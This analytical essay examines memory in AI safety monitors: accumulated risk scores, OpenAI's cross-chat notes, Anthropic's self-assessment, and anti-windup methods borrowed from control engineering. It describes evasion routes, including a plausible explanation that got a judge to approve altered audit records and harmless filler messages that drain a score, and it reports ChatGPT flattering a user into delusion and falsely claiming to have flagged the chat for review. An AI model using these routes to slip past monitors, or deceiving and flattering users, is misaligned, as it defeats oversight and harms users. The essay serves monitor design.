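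Their measure of disclosed facts depends on history in a way that is easier to justify. For each person mentioned, the monitor keeps a list of attributes, such as name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details, and squares the fraction that the assistant has revealed so far. Revealing the second of six attributes raises the squared fraction by 0.08, and revealing the sixth raises it by 0.31. This fits the case of the councillor and the running club. The order of the questions does not affect the final value.

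Even so, harmless conversations could score higher than harmful ones in testing. Many of the harmless comparison conversations were about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, and the software found more names and places in them than in the harmful conversations about invented targets. The monitor had accumulated facts correctly, but collecting facts about these historical figures does not threaten anyone's privacy.

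A session's history can lower a monitor's suspicion as well as raise it. Jia and colleagues describe an attack in which the user asks the agent to alter an audit record and presents the change as the correction of a data-entry error, needed for a report to the board. The cheaper judge allowed the first alteration. At the second step the windowed risk score passed 1.0, and the stronger judge took over. It received both the rising risk scores and the user's explanation, and it approved two more alterations and the report as routine corrections that matched the user's intent. Direct attacks of this kind succeeded in 6 of 24 runs with FinHarness and in 2 of 24 with the cheaper judge working without the accumulated scores. The runs came from only three templates, so the numbers are rough. In this trace, though, the accumulated scores triggered closer review as designed, but the stronger judge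 accepted the explanation the user had given in the opening message.

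## What do deployed assistants remember about risk?

FinHarness and THRD come from research papers that include their formulas. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the memory in their own products mostly in blog posts, which explain its purpose but rarely give a threshold or a rule for lifting a restriction. One exception is that Anthropic tells developers to clear the history after a classifier cuts off a reply. According to the posts, OpenAI carries notes from one chat to the next and plans to count the chats that ChatGPT ends, while Anthropic has Claude reassess the transcript after every reply.

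### Notes that follow a user into the next chat

OpenAI's safety summaries let ChatGPT use information about risk from earlier chats. Suppose someone tells ChatGPT on Monday that they want to hurt a former partner, and on Wednesday opens a new chat to ask how late a certain gym stays open. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about the first chat, and ChatGPT can use the note in the second to calm the situation, withhold details or suggest something safer. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI may later extend the method to biology and cybersecurity.

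Mental health experts advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much earlier context to include, and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. OpenAI has published no specific values for any of the three. It keeps the notes for "a limited time" and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in test conversations that imitate high-risk situations. In long single chats, performance improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several chats, with GPT-5.5 Instant, it improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The single-chat gains presumably come from training ChatGPT to read context better, since the notes are meant to carry information between chats. The gains across chats probably come from both the training and the notes.

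OpenAI gives no starting rates, but the reported gains limit how high they could have been. If the 52% gain on cross-chat tests of harm to others is relative, ChatGPT passed at most about 66% of those tests before the update, because 66% × 1.52 is about 100%. If the gain is in percentage points, it passed at most 48%. Either way, it failed at least a third of them. Its failure rate after the update could be close to zero or still substantial. The tests were hard by design, so they don't show how often ChatGPT fails in everyday use.

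### What a wrong note does

OpenAI also evaluated the notes themselves more than 4,000 times. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. On a scale from 1 to 5, the factuality average could mean that two thirds of the notes scored 4 and the rest scored 5, or that one in six scored 1 and the rest scored 5. The second case would be worse because serious errors in one note out of six would affect many people, while small slips in most notes would do little damage.

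Suppose a novelist works out a plot in which a nurse poisons a patient. The note records that the user asked how to poison a patient but leaves out the novel. A week later, hoping to prevent an accident, the novelist opens a new chat and asks how much of a heart medicine is dangerous for an elderly parent. ChatGPT might now withhold the figure and offer a crisis line. Anyone who read both transcripts would see the mistake, so this is distortion in the sense of the previous section, but carried from one chat to another. The note can also leave out a real threat, in which case the next chat starts with no record of it.

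In FinHarness, a mistaken risk score of 0.85 normally shrinks by 30% with each harmless message. Unless the model learns to discount older notes, a false note keeps its full effect until it expires and then disappears all at once, as a message does when it leaves a sliding window. But a note contains a reason, so if the novelist mentions that the nurse was a character, ChatGPT can weigh that explanation against the note. A stored score of 0.60 includes no reason for an explanation to address. The novelist would have to suspect that a note exists before thinking to explain, and OpenAI's post mentions no way for users to read or correct one.

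The model that writes new notes could also prolong an error if it reads old notes. It could copy the error into a new note with a new expiry date, restarting the "limited time." OpenAI has not described this part of the design, so this is only a possible fault.

OpenAI compared responses in ordinary chats with and without the notes and found no meaningful preference for either. This is reassuring about the average user, but serious errors in the notes should affect only a small share of everyday chats, so the comparison would barely reflect the experience of the people affected by them.

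### Warning signs, ended chats and paused accounts

OpenAI also keeps a slower memory for each account. Automated tools flag an account or a conversation, and trained staff read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation, and any pattern of behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, refer the case for closer investigation, or find a violation that leads to a ban. Users can appeal, which is a kind of release rule, although it depends on a reviewer's decision rather than on how the user behaves afterwards.

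On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced several additions in a post titled *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) quotes the post at length and separates existing measures from promised ones. When recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will be more conservative about sharing information that could be misused. When a user seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone, ChatGPT will be able to end the chat automatically. If it ends several chats for that reason, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, confirms that the ended chats and paused accounts apply to users of all ages.

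| Measure | Status on 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Age prediction | In place |
| Alerts to parents when OpenAI deactivates a teen's account over violence | In place since July |
| More conservative answers after warning signs in recent chats | Due to start rolling out "in the next few weeks" |
| Automatic ending of chats, and temporary account pauses | Due to start rolling out "in the next few weeks" |
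| The same conservative limits for users whom OpenAI predicts to be under 18, without any warning signs | In development |
| Alerts to parents when OpenAI pauses a teen's account | In development |

*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) gives the same timetable. A start by early December would fit that timetable, but the timetable does not confirm that the measures launched, and OpenAI gave no date for any single measure. The new chat endings and pauses are therefore best treated as announced rather than established features of ChatGPT.

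The planned pause depends on how OpenAI counts ended chats. Suppose the limit is three, and a crime writer's research leads ChatGPT to end one chat every four months. If ended chats never drop out of the count, it works like the plain sum in the previous section, and the writer reaches the limit within a year. If OpenAI counts only the last 30 days, the count never exceeds one. OpenAI's wording ("recent", "multiple", "temporarily") doesn't specify the limit, the period, or whether the count returns to zero after a pause. If it doesn't reset, one more ended chat could bring another pause.

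The post does not define warning signs either, and OpenAI says it is still working on how to recognize them reliably. The company may share more in early 2027, when it plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, with anonymized examples and data for the second half of 2026.

### Claude rereads the conversation

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that needs no running score. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, what priority it should have for human review, and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence explanation. The assessment takes little extra compute because the system still holds its intermediate calculations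 for the whole conversation, so Claude doesn't have to reprocess the text.

A Chinese press summary, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), adds that users cannot see the assessments and that the assessments do not enter the context for later turns. A flag therefore has no direct effect on Claude's next answer. Anthropic groups the flags by organization each night, and any consequences come later, from the people who review them. Self-assessment uses the history as a session-level monitor does, but it never puts the assistant in restricted mode.

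The fraud officer's chat shows how rereading the transcript differs from carrying a score forward. Suppose the officer's next message had been, "A customer forwarded this to me, and I need to warn the others." A FinHarness-style monitor would still label that message unsafe, because its update rule uses only the two scores. A model that rereads the transcript can use the explanation to reassess the email. Earlier assessments stay out of its context, so a mistaken one cannot influence the next.

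Rereading the transcript can also fail in ways that a stored score cannot. The transcript may contain dishonest explanations, and the stronger judge in FinHarness accepted one when it approved the altered audit records. Llama Guard 3 usually missed more attacks when it could see the earlier turns. A stored score is crude, but a user cannot directly lower it with a plausible explanation.

Self-assessment is also weaker here because the model that wrote the reply judges it. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, notes that a small separate classifier understands less but is isolated from the prompt that got the main model to cooperate. If a role-play has led Claude to treat a request as legitimate, that role-play is still in the context when Claude assesses the conversation. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-checks with fixed controls that the model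 cannot override.

The published results suggest that the method works well despite this. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another model, so harm that both models miss does not lower them. Since June, the method has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, which is better evidence of its practical value.

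A false-positive rate of 1% is easier to accept in a review queue than in a system that refuses automatically. In a million harmless conversations, it would produce 10,000 flags. Reviewers could sort these by priority, whereas automatic refusals would interrupt all 10,000 conversations.

The nightly grouping also reintroduces accumulation. Claude assesses the same conversation after every reply, so one misread message near the start of a chat with thirty replies could produce up to thirty flags. That single mistake would resemble persistent misuse if the review system counts flags rather than conversations. FinHarness had the same problem when its window recorded one message's score several times.

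Anthropic also runs classifiers during the conversation. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* describes them as Claude models with special instructions or extra training, each looking for a specific type of violation. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the company has published no threshold for its gravest response, a report to the police. Brinsa describes two such reports within six weeks. In the first, a user claimed on a Friday in August to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as the target. Anthropic notified the police the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man later told a newspaper that he had been joking.

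### Flags on a million-word transcript

In May 2025 ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation lasted 300 hours and more than a million words. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analyzed the transcript with Brooks's permission and writes in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) that OpenAI's own safety tooling "repeatedly flags" ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

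The flags came from Adler running some of OpenAI's classifiers on the transcript afterwards, not from OpenAI's systems during the conversation, as *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* and Futurism report. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with the user and more than 90% as affirming the user's uniqueness.

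Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, quotes Adler's conclusion that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect the problem and that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The first claim is well supported, since the classifiers detected the problem when Adler ran them. The second is an inference, because it is unclear whether OpenAI was running any such classifier on live chats at the time. The system may have failed to act on the classifiers' readings, or it may have had no readings to act on. OpenAI told Nolan that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and begun encouraging breaks in long sessions.

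At a flag rate of 85%, even a simple memory of ChatGPT's last 20 messages would have held about 17 flagged ones. Whether 17 is alarming depends on how many flags a normal chat produces, since an assistant helping someone edit a recipe may also agree with nearly everything. These classifiers score the assistant's messages, whereas FinHarness's session score follows the user's. A monitor that scored only Brooks's messages could have missed much of the problem, because the risk lay largely in what ChatGPT kept telling him.

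The emails that Brooks sent to OpenAI are firmer evidence of a warning that was not acted on, because the company certainly received them. ChatGPT had told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this. Brooks then wrote to the support team, described severe psychological harm and offered the full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name that ChatGPT used for him. He asked for the case to go to the Trust & Safety or legal team and got a general message about chatbot errors. He wrote again with more detail and files of excerpts, but still saw no sign that his reports had reached anyone who could act on them.

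## What is windup, and can a safety monitor suffer from it?

Brooks's warning emails produced no useful response. A monitor with a memory can have the opposite fault and keep responding long after the reason has gone. One cause is windup, in which a stored total keeps growing after the response has reached its limit.

### A heating system left on overnight

Like cruise control, many heating controllers set a valve using the current gap between target and actual temperature, plus the integral of past gaps. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) simulates a building whose heating plant shuts down from 22:00 to 06:00 while its controller stays on, with its target still set to 21 °C.

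With the plant off, the room cools and the controller cannot close the gap. Its command to the valve soon reaches the maximum, fully open, but the integral is only a number in the controller's memory, so it keeps growing all night. At 06:00 the plant restarts and the room warms past 21 °C. The gap has now changed sign, so the integral starts to shrink, but it is still so large that the valve stays fully open when the room is already too warm.

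In the simulation, the room temperature overshot its target by more than 6 °C and did not recover before the run ended. Either of two protections kept the overshoot below 0.5 °C. One of them disables the controller while the plant is off.

With the review's settings, a room one degree too cold adds about 0.03 to the integral every minute, and a total of 1 opens the valve fully. If the room averaged five degrees below target for eight hours, the integral would reach 75. If the room then stayed six degrees too warm, removing the excess would take more than six hours.

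### A monitor that keeps counting while it refuses

In a safety monitor, refusal corresponds to the fully open valve. Once the assistant refuses everything, a higher session score has no further effect on the chat, but the update rule may still raise the score. The user then has to bring the score back down by that extra amount before the assistant answers normally again.

Suppose each turn adds the turn score minus an allowance of 0.2, and the assistant refuses whenever C is 1 or more:

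C(now) = C(before) + s − 0.2

A programmer asks how to kill a process, and the scorer wrongly scores the question 0.7. Each message with that score adds 0.5 to C, so refusals begin at the second. The programmer keeps rephrasing the question, each version scores 0.7, and after ten attempts C is 5. The programmer then asks about something else, and every message scores 0. C falls by 0.2 a turn and reaches 1.0 after 20 turns, which is still enough for a refusal. The 21st message on the new topic is the first to get a normal answer.

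If C is capped at 1.2, it is 1.2 after the ten attempts, 1.0 after the first harmless message, and 0.8 after the second. Recovery takes 2 turns instead of 21. Refusals still begin at the second attempt, because the cap has no effect until C has passed the limit.

These numbers are invented, and the recovery time is sensitive to them. If harmless messages score 0.1 instead of 0, the uncapped monitor takes 41 turns to recover and the capped one takes 3.

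Gandy and Lau (2012), in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, describe a statistical counterpart. They wanted to monitor hospitals, which can get worse and then recover, and which can't be switched off and restarted after an alarm like a machine. In one simulated stream of 100 readings, the trouble lasted from time 20 to time 60. A CUSUM chart with no cap signalled from 33 to 86. With a cap at twice the alarm threshold, it signalled from 33 to 66, so the cap cut the overrun from 26 steps to 6 without delaying the alarm. A chart that returned to zero after every alarm signalled at 33, 37, 49 and 56, and did not show when the trouble ended. Lau and Gandy (2012), in *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts*, call the floor and the cap "holding barriers" and prove that capped charts of this kind are optimal under a formal criterion.

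The comparison with heating is imperfect because ten risky messages may be better evidence of a determined attacker than two, whereas a night without heat doesn't indicate how much heat the room needs at noon. A longer restriction after ten attempts could therefore be good policy, but in the uncapped monitor nobody chose its length. Each extra risky message takes two and a half harmless ones to offset (0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5), whether it comes from an attacker or the programmer. A designer who wants longer restrictions for persistent users can write an explicit rule that sets their length.

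SafeDream, the conversation monitor from Yan and colleagues, comes close to the uncapped rule. Its CUSUM score has a floor at zero and no ceiling, and an alarm makes the assistant refuse. The allowance it subtracts from each reading could also make recovery slow. Gandy and Lau subtract half of the shift they want to detect, so normal readings pull their chart steadily down. SafeDream subtracts the average harmless reading, so harmless messages don't change the score on average. A score far above the threshold would come back down only through a chance run of unusually low readings.

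This follows from the published formula, not from any observed failure. SafeDream's tests measure only the timing of the first alarm. If the system ends the conversation at that alarm, windup does no harm.

### Credit from a harmless opening

A score can also build up in the other direction. Under the same rule, C(now) = C(before) + s − 0.2, 30 harmless messages that score 0 lower C from 0 to −6. The assistant already answers normally at 0, so this drop doesn't change its behavior at first. If the user then makes risky requests that score 0.7 each, C rises by 0.5 a turn and takes 14 turns to reach 1, instead of the 2 it would have taken without the harmless messages.

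Control engineers also use the word "windup" for this case. *SPPID* (2026) presents an optimization method in which a controller sets the penalty for breaking a constraint. The penalty cannot go below zero, but a plain integrator's value keeps falling without bound while the solution satisfies the constraint with room to spare. The paper calls this "integrator windup", and its method prevents it by feeding the penalty actually applied back into the integrator.

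CUSUM's floor at zero is a simpler fix because it discards the credit at each turn. After 30 or 3,000 harmless messages, C is 0, and two risky turns bring it to 1.

Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, show how the lack of a floor can delay an alarm about a surgeon's results. They compare two monitoring charts, the VLAD (variable life-adjusted display) and a CUSUM. The VLAD keeps a running sum of expected minus actual deaths and has no floor, so it "can build up credit". In one simulation, patients die at the expected rate of 10%, except for patients 94 to 99, who all die. At patient 100, the VLAD was past its limit in 32% of the runs and the CUSUM in 100%.

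The floor explains why the CUSUM never missed, but it may not explain the whole gap between the two charts, because they also use different scores and limits. In this test, each death adds about 0.60 to the CUSUM and each survival subtracts about 0.10. The CUSUM cannot fall below zero, so six deaths in a row bring it to at least 3.59, above the limit of 3.4, however good the earlier record was. When the death rate was too high from the first patient, the VLAD had no chance to build up credit, and it did better than the CUSUM for the first 50 patients.

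The same simulation also shows windup at the top. Steiner and Woodall left the CUSUM running after the alarm, with a floor but no cap. The death rate had been back to normal since patient 100, but 37% of the charts were still past the limit at patient 150 and 22% at patient 200. Recovery was slow because the score falls by only about 0.03 per patient on average when patients die at the normal rate. Preventing this requires a cap or some other remedy, since a floor only protects against slow detection.

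### When evidence multiplies

Some statistical tests multiply evidence instead of adding it, and a long harmless opening can slow them down in the same way. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, message by message, that the session is harmful. Each message multiplies the gambler's money by some factor. The bets must be fair, meaning that in a harmless session the factor averages at most 1, whatever the earlier messages were. Reaching $100 is then strong evidence of harm, because at most one harmless session in a hundred would ever get there, however long the sessions last.

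Suppose an ordinary message multiplies the money by 0.8 and a suspicious one doubles it. This is fair as long as no more than one harmless message in six looks suspicious. If every message is suspicious from the start, the gambler reaches $100 at the seventh. After 30 ordinary messages, though, the gambler has about a tenth of a cent left and needs 17 suspicious messages to reach $100. *Retrain or not retrain*, a 2021 paper on deciding when a prediction model needs retraining, warns that recovering the lost capital may take a long time. Each ordinary message subtracts a fixed amount from the logarithm of the money, so the logarithm behaves like the sum without a floor.

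The remedy in *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) amounts to adding a new gambler with a fresh dollar at every message. The early gamblers lose nearly everything during a harmless opening, but the one who arrives when the trouble starts has a full dollar to bet. Each gambler's fortune is called an e-process, and an e-detector combines these fortunes by taking either the largest, as CUSUM does, or the total, as Shiryaev–Roberts does.

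In the basic version nobody has to track every gambler separately. If L is the factor for the current message and M is the detector's value, the two updates are:

M(now) = L × max( M(before), 1 )  (largest fortune)

M(now) = L × ( M(before) + 1 )  (total)

The 1 in each formula represents the newcomer's dollar. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the 1 in the first formula corresponds to CUSUM's floor of 0.

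As a compromise, *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), which checks whether a deployed model's stated probabilities are still accurate, gives each later gambler a smaller stake: 1/2 of a dollar at the first step, 1/6 at the second, 1/12 at the third, and so on. All the stakes add up to one dollar.

The table gives the number of suspicious messages that each method needs to reach 100 in the example, after harmless openings of different lengths.

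| Method | No opening | 30 harmless messages | 100 harmless messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gambler from the start | 7 | 17 | 39 |
| New gamblers with shrinking stakes | 8 | 14 | 18 |
| New gamblers, largest fortune | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| New gamblers, total | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The faster methods give a weaker guarantee about false alarms. With one gambler or with shrinking stakes, at most 1% of harmless sessions ever set off an alarm. With a full dollar at every message, the guarantee is only that a false alarm takes at least 100 messages on average. A service with a million harmless messages a day could have up to 10,000 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold from 100 to 10,000 would lower that to about 100, but the largest-fortune method would then need 14 suspicious messages instead of 7.

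Shin and colleagues recommend the total when designers know too little about normal data to tune the threshold, because at the same threshold the total never raises the alarm later than the largest fortune does. They demonstrate their detector on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball scores, starting with the team's poor 2010–11 season. The detector, set to average at least 1,000 games between false alarms, signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

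Later work extends the idea to cases where less is known in advance. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) also restarts the test from every past candidate time and reports much shorter delays than a test that runs from the beginning. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) covers cases where behavior is unknown both before and after the change. This is closer to a chat, where a monitor has no record of what is normal for a new user. All these guarantees still depend on the bets being fair, and a fraud officer who legitimately pastes in scam emails all day could make them unfair.

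An e-detector also does not prevent windup after an alarm, because the standard procedure stops at the first alarm. If a monitor kept the largest-fortune version running through ten more suspicious messages, its value would climb from 128 to 131,072. It would then take 33 turns of ordinary messages to bring the value back below 100.

### Which rules can wind up?

Windup in the strict sense requires a score that keeps growing after the monitor has applied its strictest response. The papers on these monitors do not classify their update rules by whether this can happen, so the classification below is inferred from the formulas. The recovery times are calculated, not measured, and assume that risky messages score 0.7 and harmless ones 0.

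| Rule | Refuses from | Harmless turns to recover after 2 risky turns | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with allowance 0.2 and floor, no cap | 1 | 1 | 21 | 121 |
| The same, capped at 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Leaky sum, γ = 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Maximum with decay, γ = 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum with a latch (γ = 1) | 0.5 | never | never | never |

Only the uncapped sum winds up without limit, but the leaky sum winds up to a ceiling that can be very high if the leak is slow. With γ at 0.95, the leaky sum takes 34 harmless turns to recover from ten risky ones, which is longer than the uncapped sum takes.

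A maximum-based score cannot wind up. It never exceeds the highest turn score, so fifty equally risky messages score no higher than one. A clamped score can wind up only by the distance between the refusal threshold and the clamp, which is 0.2 in the table. But either kind of score can stay high. In the last row of the table, as in the FinHarness rule after Jia and colleagues' latch has closed, the score stays within its bound but never comes down. The resulting lockout is not caused by windup, so a cap would not fix it.

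A monitor's score can be bounded while a count behind it is not. The *Peak + Accumulation* score never exceeds 1, but it depends on the share of turns that match, which falls more slowly after many matches than after a few. Suppose that all the matches fall in one category of weight 0.5, no bonuses apply, and the application keeps sending the blocked messages as part of the history. After two matches, Corll's proxy lets a user through at the third harmless message, but after ten it does so only at the thirteenth. The heating system likewise had a limit on the valve but none on the integral. To rule out windup, a designer has to check the quantities the monitor stores as well as the score it reports.

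The blended score from Mishra and colleagues also stays between 0 and 1, but its measure of disclosed facts can remain high through any number of harmless turns. This persistence is easier to defend than in the programmer's case, because changing the subject later doesn't undo the disclosure.

Weighted averages also stay within the range of the turn scores, but they can be slow to react. Khoo and Teh (2009), in *A study on the effects of trends due to inertia*, simulated control charts from manufacturing and found that a weighted-average chart reacts slowly if it is on the wrong side of its center line when a shift begins. Their CUSUM chart did not have this problem. In a chat monitor the delay has a limit, because turn scores cannot be negative. If a monitor refuses when its exponential average reaches 0.5, and the average keeps 70% of its old value each turn, then four messages scoring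 0.7 will raise it from zero to the threshold, whether 30 or 3,000 harmless turns came before.

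## Which anti-windup methods carry over from control engineering?

Control engineers prevent windup with small changes to the update rule, often a single line of code. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) simulate a car on cruise control climbing a hill so steep that full throttle is barely enough. Windup makes the car overshoot its set speed and take another 15 seconds to settle. With anti-windup, the throttle starts to close as soon as the car passes its set speed, and the large overshoot disappears.

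A safety monitor could borrow four of these methods. Engineers designed them for throttles and valves, so the monitor versions here are analogies. The turn counts are calculated, not measured.

The example of the programmer who asked how to kill a process is a convenient test case. The monitor in that example added s − 0.2 to C at each turn, never let C fall below zero, and refused to answer whenever C was 1 or higher. Ten messages wrongly rated 0.7 raised C to 5, and after that the programmer didn't get a normal answer until the 21st harmless message.

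### Clamping the score

A clamp is the cap from the previous section, a ceiling on the stored value:

C(now) = min( 1.2, C(before) + s − 0.2 )

The height of the clamp determines the longest a restriction can last after a burst of any length, so a designer can choose that maximum first and set the clamp to match. For a maximum of ten turns, the clamp should be set to 2.8.

*Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* (Sarhadi, 2026) calls this integral clipping and notes that engineers may let the integral command only 50% to 80% of the actuator's range. The rest has to come from the controller's reaction to the present error. A monitor could do the same by clamping C at 0.8 and refusing when the current turn's score plus C reaches 1. Refusals would still begin at the programmer's second attempt (0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2), but the first harmless message would get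 a normal answer, because 0 + 0.8 is below 1. While C stays at 0.8, the assistant would refuse any message that scores 0.2 or more.

The drawback is that memory alone could never cause a refusal, even though a main reason for having a memory was to catch attacks that end with a harmless-looking question. The stranger tracking the councillor, for example, ends by asking which evening a running club trains. If that question scores 0.1, the total is at most 0.9 and the assistant answers, however suspicious the earlier questions were.

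### Conditional integration

Conditional integration stops adding error to the integral while the actuator is at its limit. *Anti-Windup in PID Control* (Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic version in which the controller checks whether its last command was within the actuator's limits. If it was, the controller adds the new error to the integral as usual. Otherwise, it leaves the integral unchanged.

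A monitor that copied this literally would lock the programmer out. C would reach 1, the sum would freeze, and no number of harmless messages could lower it. An industrial controller escapes because its command also includes a term for the present error, which can bring the command back within limits while the integral is frozen. A monitor that relies on C alone has no such term, so it should block only the increases. When C(before) is 1 or more, the rule becomes:

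C(now) = C(before) + min( 0, s − 0.2 )

C now goes to 0.5, then 1.0, and stays at 1.0 for the other eight attempts. The first harmless message lowers it to 0.8 and gets a normal answer.

This rule can still overshoot by one message. If C is 0.9 and the next message scores 1.0, C jumps to 1.7, and the user has to wait until the fourth harmless message. Adding a clamp at 1.2 shortens the wait to the second.

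### Back-calculation

Back-calculation lets the sum pass the limit and then drains the excess. The controller compares the command it computed with the command the actuator could carry out, and feeds the difference back into the integral. Caparroz and colleagues call it the most widely used method in industry. For a monitor with a limit of 1, the rule is:

C(now) = C(before) + s − 0.2 − max( 0, C(before) − 1 ) / T

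T is the tracking time constant, measured here in turns. A smaller T removes the excess faster. With T = 2, each turn removes half of whatever was above the limit. Over the ten risky messages, C takes the values 0.50, 1.00, 1.50, 1.75, 1.88, 1.94, 1.97, 1.98, 1.99 and 2.00. It settles near 2 because half of the excess is then 0.5, which cancels the 0.5 each message adds. The first harmless message lowers C to 1.30 and the second lowers it to 0.95, so the second gets a normal answer.

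With T = 5 the programmer would wait until the sixth harmless message, and with T = 10 until the ninth. When T is 2 or 5, the wait is the same after fifty risky messages as after ten, but it does depend on how severe they are. With T = 2, if ten messages score 1.0 instead of 0.7, C settles near 2.6 and recovery takes three turns instead of two. A low clamp removes this effect of severity, which is one reason to prefer back-calculation.

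T can also be too small. Åström and Murray warn that if the feedback is too strong, measurement noise can reset the integral when it shouldn't. In the monitor, T = 0.25 would subtract four times the excess. The programmer's third message would raise C to 1.5, and the fourth would lower it to 0 (1.5 + 0.5 − 2.0). The assistant would then answer the fourth message even though it scored as high as the third. If T is at least one turn, the correction never removes more than the excess.

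Engineers have rules for choosing the constant T, but they are hard to apply to a monitor. The usual rule of thumb sets T equal to the integral time, which is the ratio between the controller's reaction to the present error and its reaction to the accumulated error. The programmer's monitor doesn't react to the present error, so the ratio doesn't exist. Caparroz and colleagues looked for better values by simulating an outside disturbance that holds the actuator at its limit and then ends, which is the nearest equivalent to a burst of risky messages. The best T was always shorter than the rule of thumb suggests, and in one example it cut the total error by 38%. Their formulas need the process's own reaction speed, and nobody has that figure for a person in a chat. They also found that no method was best everywhere. When the target was out of the actuator's reach, the wrong choice could be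 up to 15 times worse than the best one. For a monitor, it makes more sense to base T on the recovery time the designer wants.

In a controller that Åström and Murray describe, the same feedback path makes the integral follow a human operator's commands during manual control, so the output doesn't jump when automatic control resumes. Monitors could have a similar problem. Suppose a reviewer reads the programmer's chat and lifts the restriction while C is still 5. Unless the system also lowers C, the refusals will return with the next message.

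### Resetting at saturation

The crudest method sets C to zero as soon as it reaches the limit. (Sarhadi uses "integrator resetting" as another name for back-calculation, which is gentler.) The programmer's first message brings C to 0.5 and gets an answer. The second brings it to 1.0, so the assistant refuses and the monitor resets C to 0. The assistant then answers the third message, refuses the fourth, and keeps alternating. This helps the programmer, but an attacker would also get answers to five of the ten messages.

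Gandy and Lau's restarting chart had a related fault, and the Clegg integrator in control engineering has a similar one. The integrator resets to zero whenever the error reaches zero, so it can make a system oscillate if holding the target requires a constant nonzero input.

Resetting C to 0.5 instead of 0 would fix this example, because each further message at 0.7 would bring C back to exactly 1. But every other message scoring 0.6 would still get through. A reset works better if refusals don't depend on C. The monitor can then clear C while a separate rule keeps the assistant in restricted mode. This doesn't settle who or what may end the restriction.

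The table compares the methods after ten messages that each score 0.7. In the last column, an attacker sends harmless filler until another message scoring 0.7 would get an answer. For that to happen, C must first fall below 0.5.

| Method | C after ten risky messages | Risky messages answered | First harmless message to get a normal answer | Filler messages the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
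| No protection | 5.0 | 1 | 21st | 23 |
| Clamp at 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 2nd | 4 |
| Conditional integration, increases blocked | 1.0 | 1 | 1st | 3 |
| Back-calculation, T = 2 | 2.0 | 1 | 2nd | 5 |
| Reset to zero | 0 | 5 | 1st | 0 |

### What engineers can prove

There is a large body of theory on anti-windup for machines. Åström and Murray test whether a system with back-calculation is stable by combining the equations of the process, the controller and the feedback path into one function and plotting its frequency response as a curve in the complex plane. The system is stable if the whole curve stays to the right of the vertical line through −1. Engineers can use this test only if they can write down the equations of the process.

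*A tutorial on modern anti-windup design* (Galeani et al., 2009) surveys two families of more elaborate methods, direct linear anti-windup and model recovery anti-windup, and gives the conditions under which each ensures stability and performance. Model recovery methods run a model of the machine alongside the real one to estimate how far the actuator's limits have moved it from the path it would otherwise have taken. An equivalent monitor would have to estimate how the user would have behaved if the assistant could have refused more than completely, which has no clear meaning.

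In *Integrator Anti-Windup Design for Servo-Controllers with Position Constraints*, Lavretsky (2025) builds anti-windup protection from control barrier functions, which restrict how a quantity may change as it nears a boundary so that it never crosses. The method keeps the integrator bounded and preserves stability, and Lavretsky illustrates it with a flight control problem. It applies to linear systems that are open-loop stable, meaning that they settle by themselves with the controller off.

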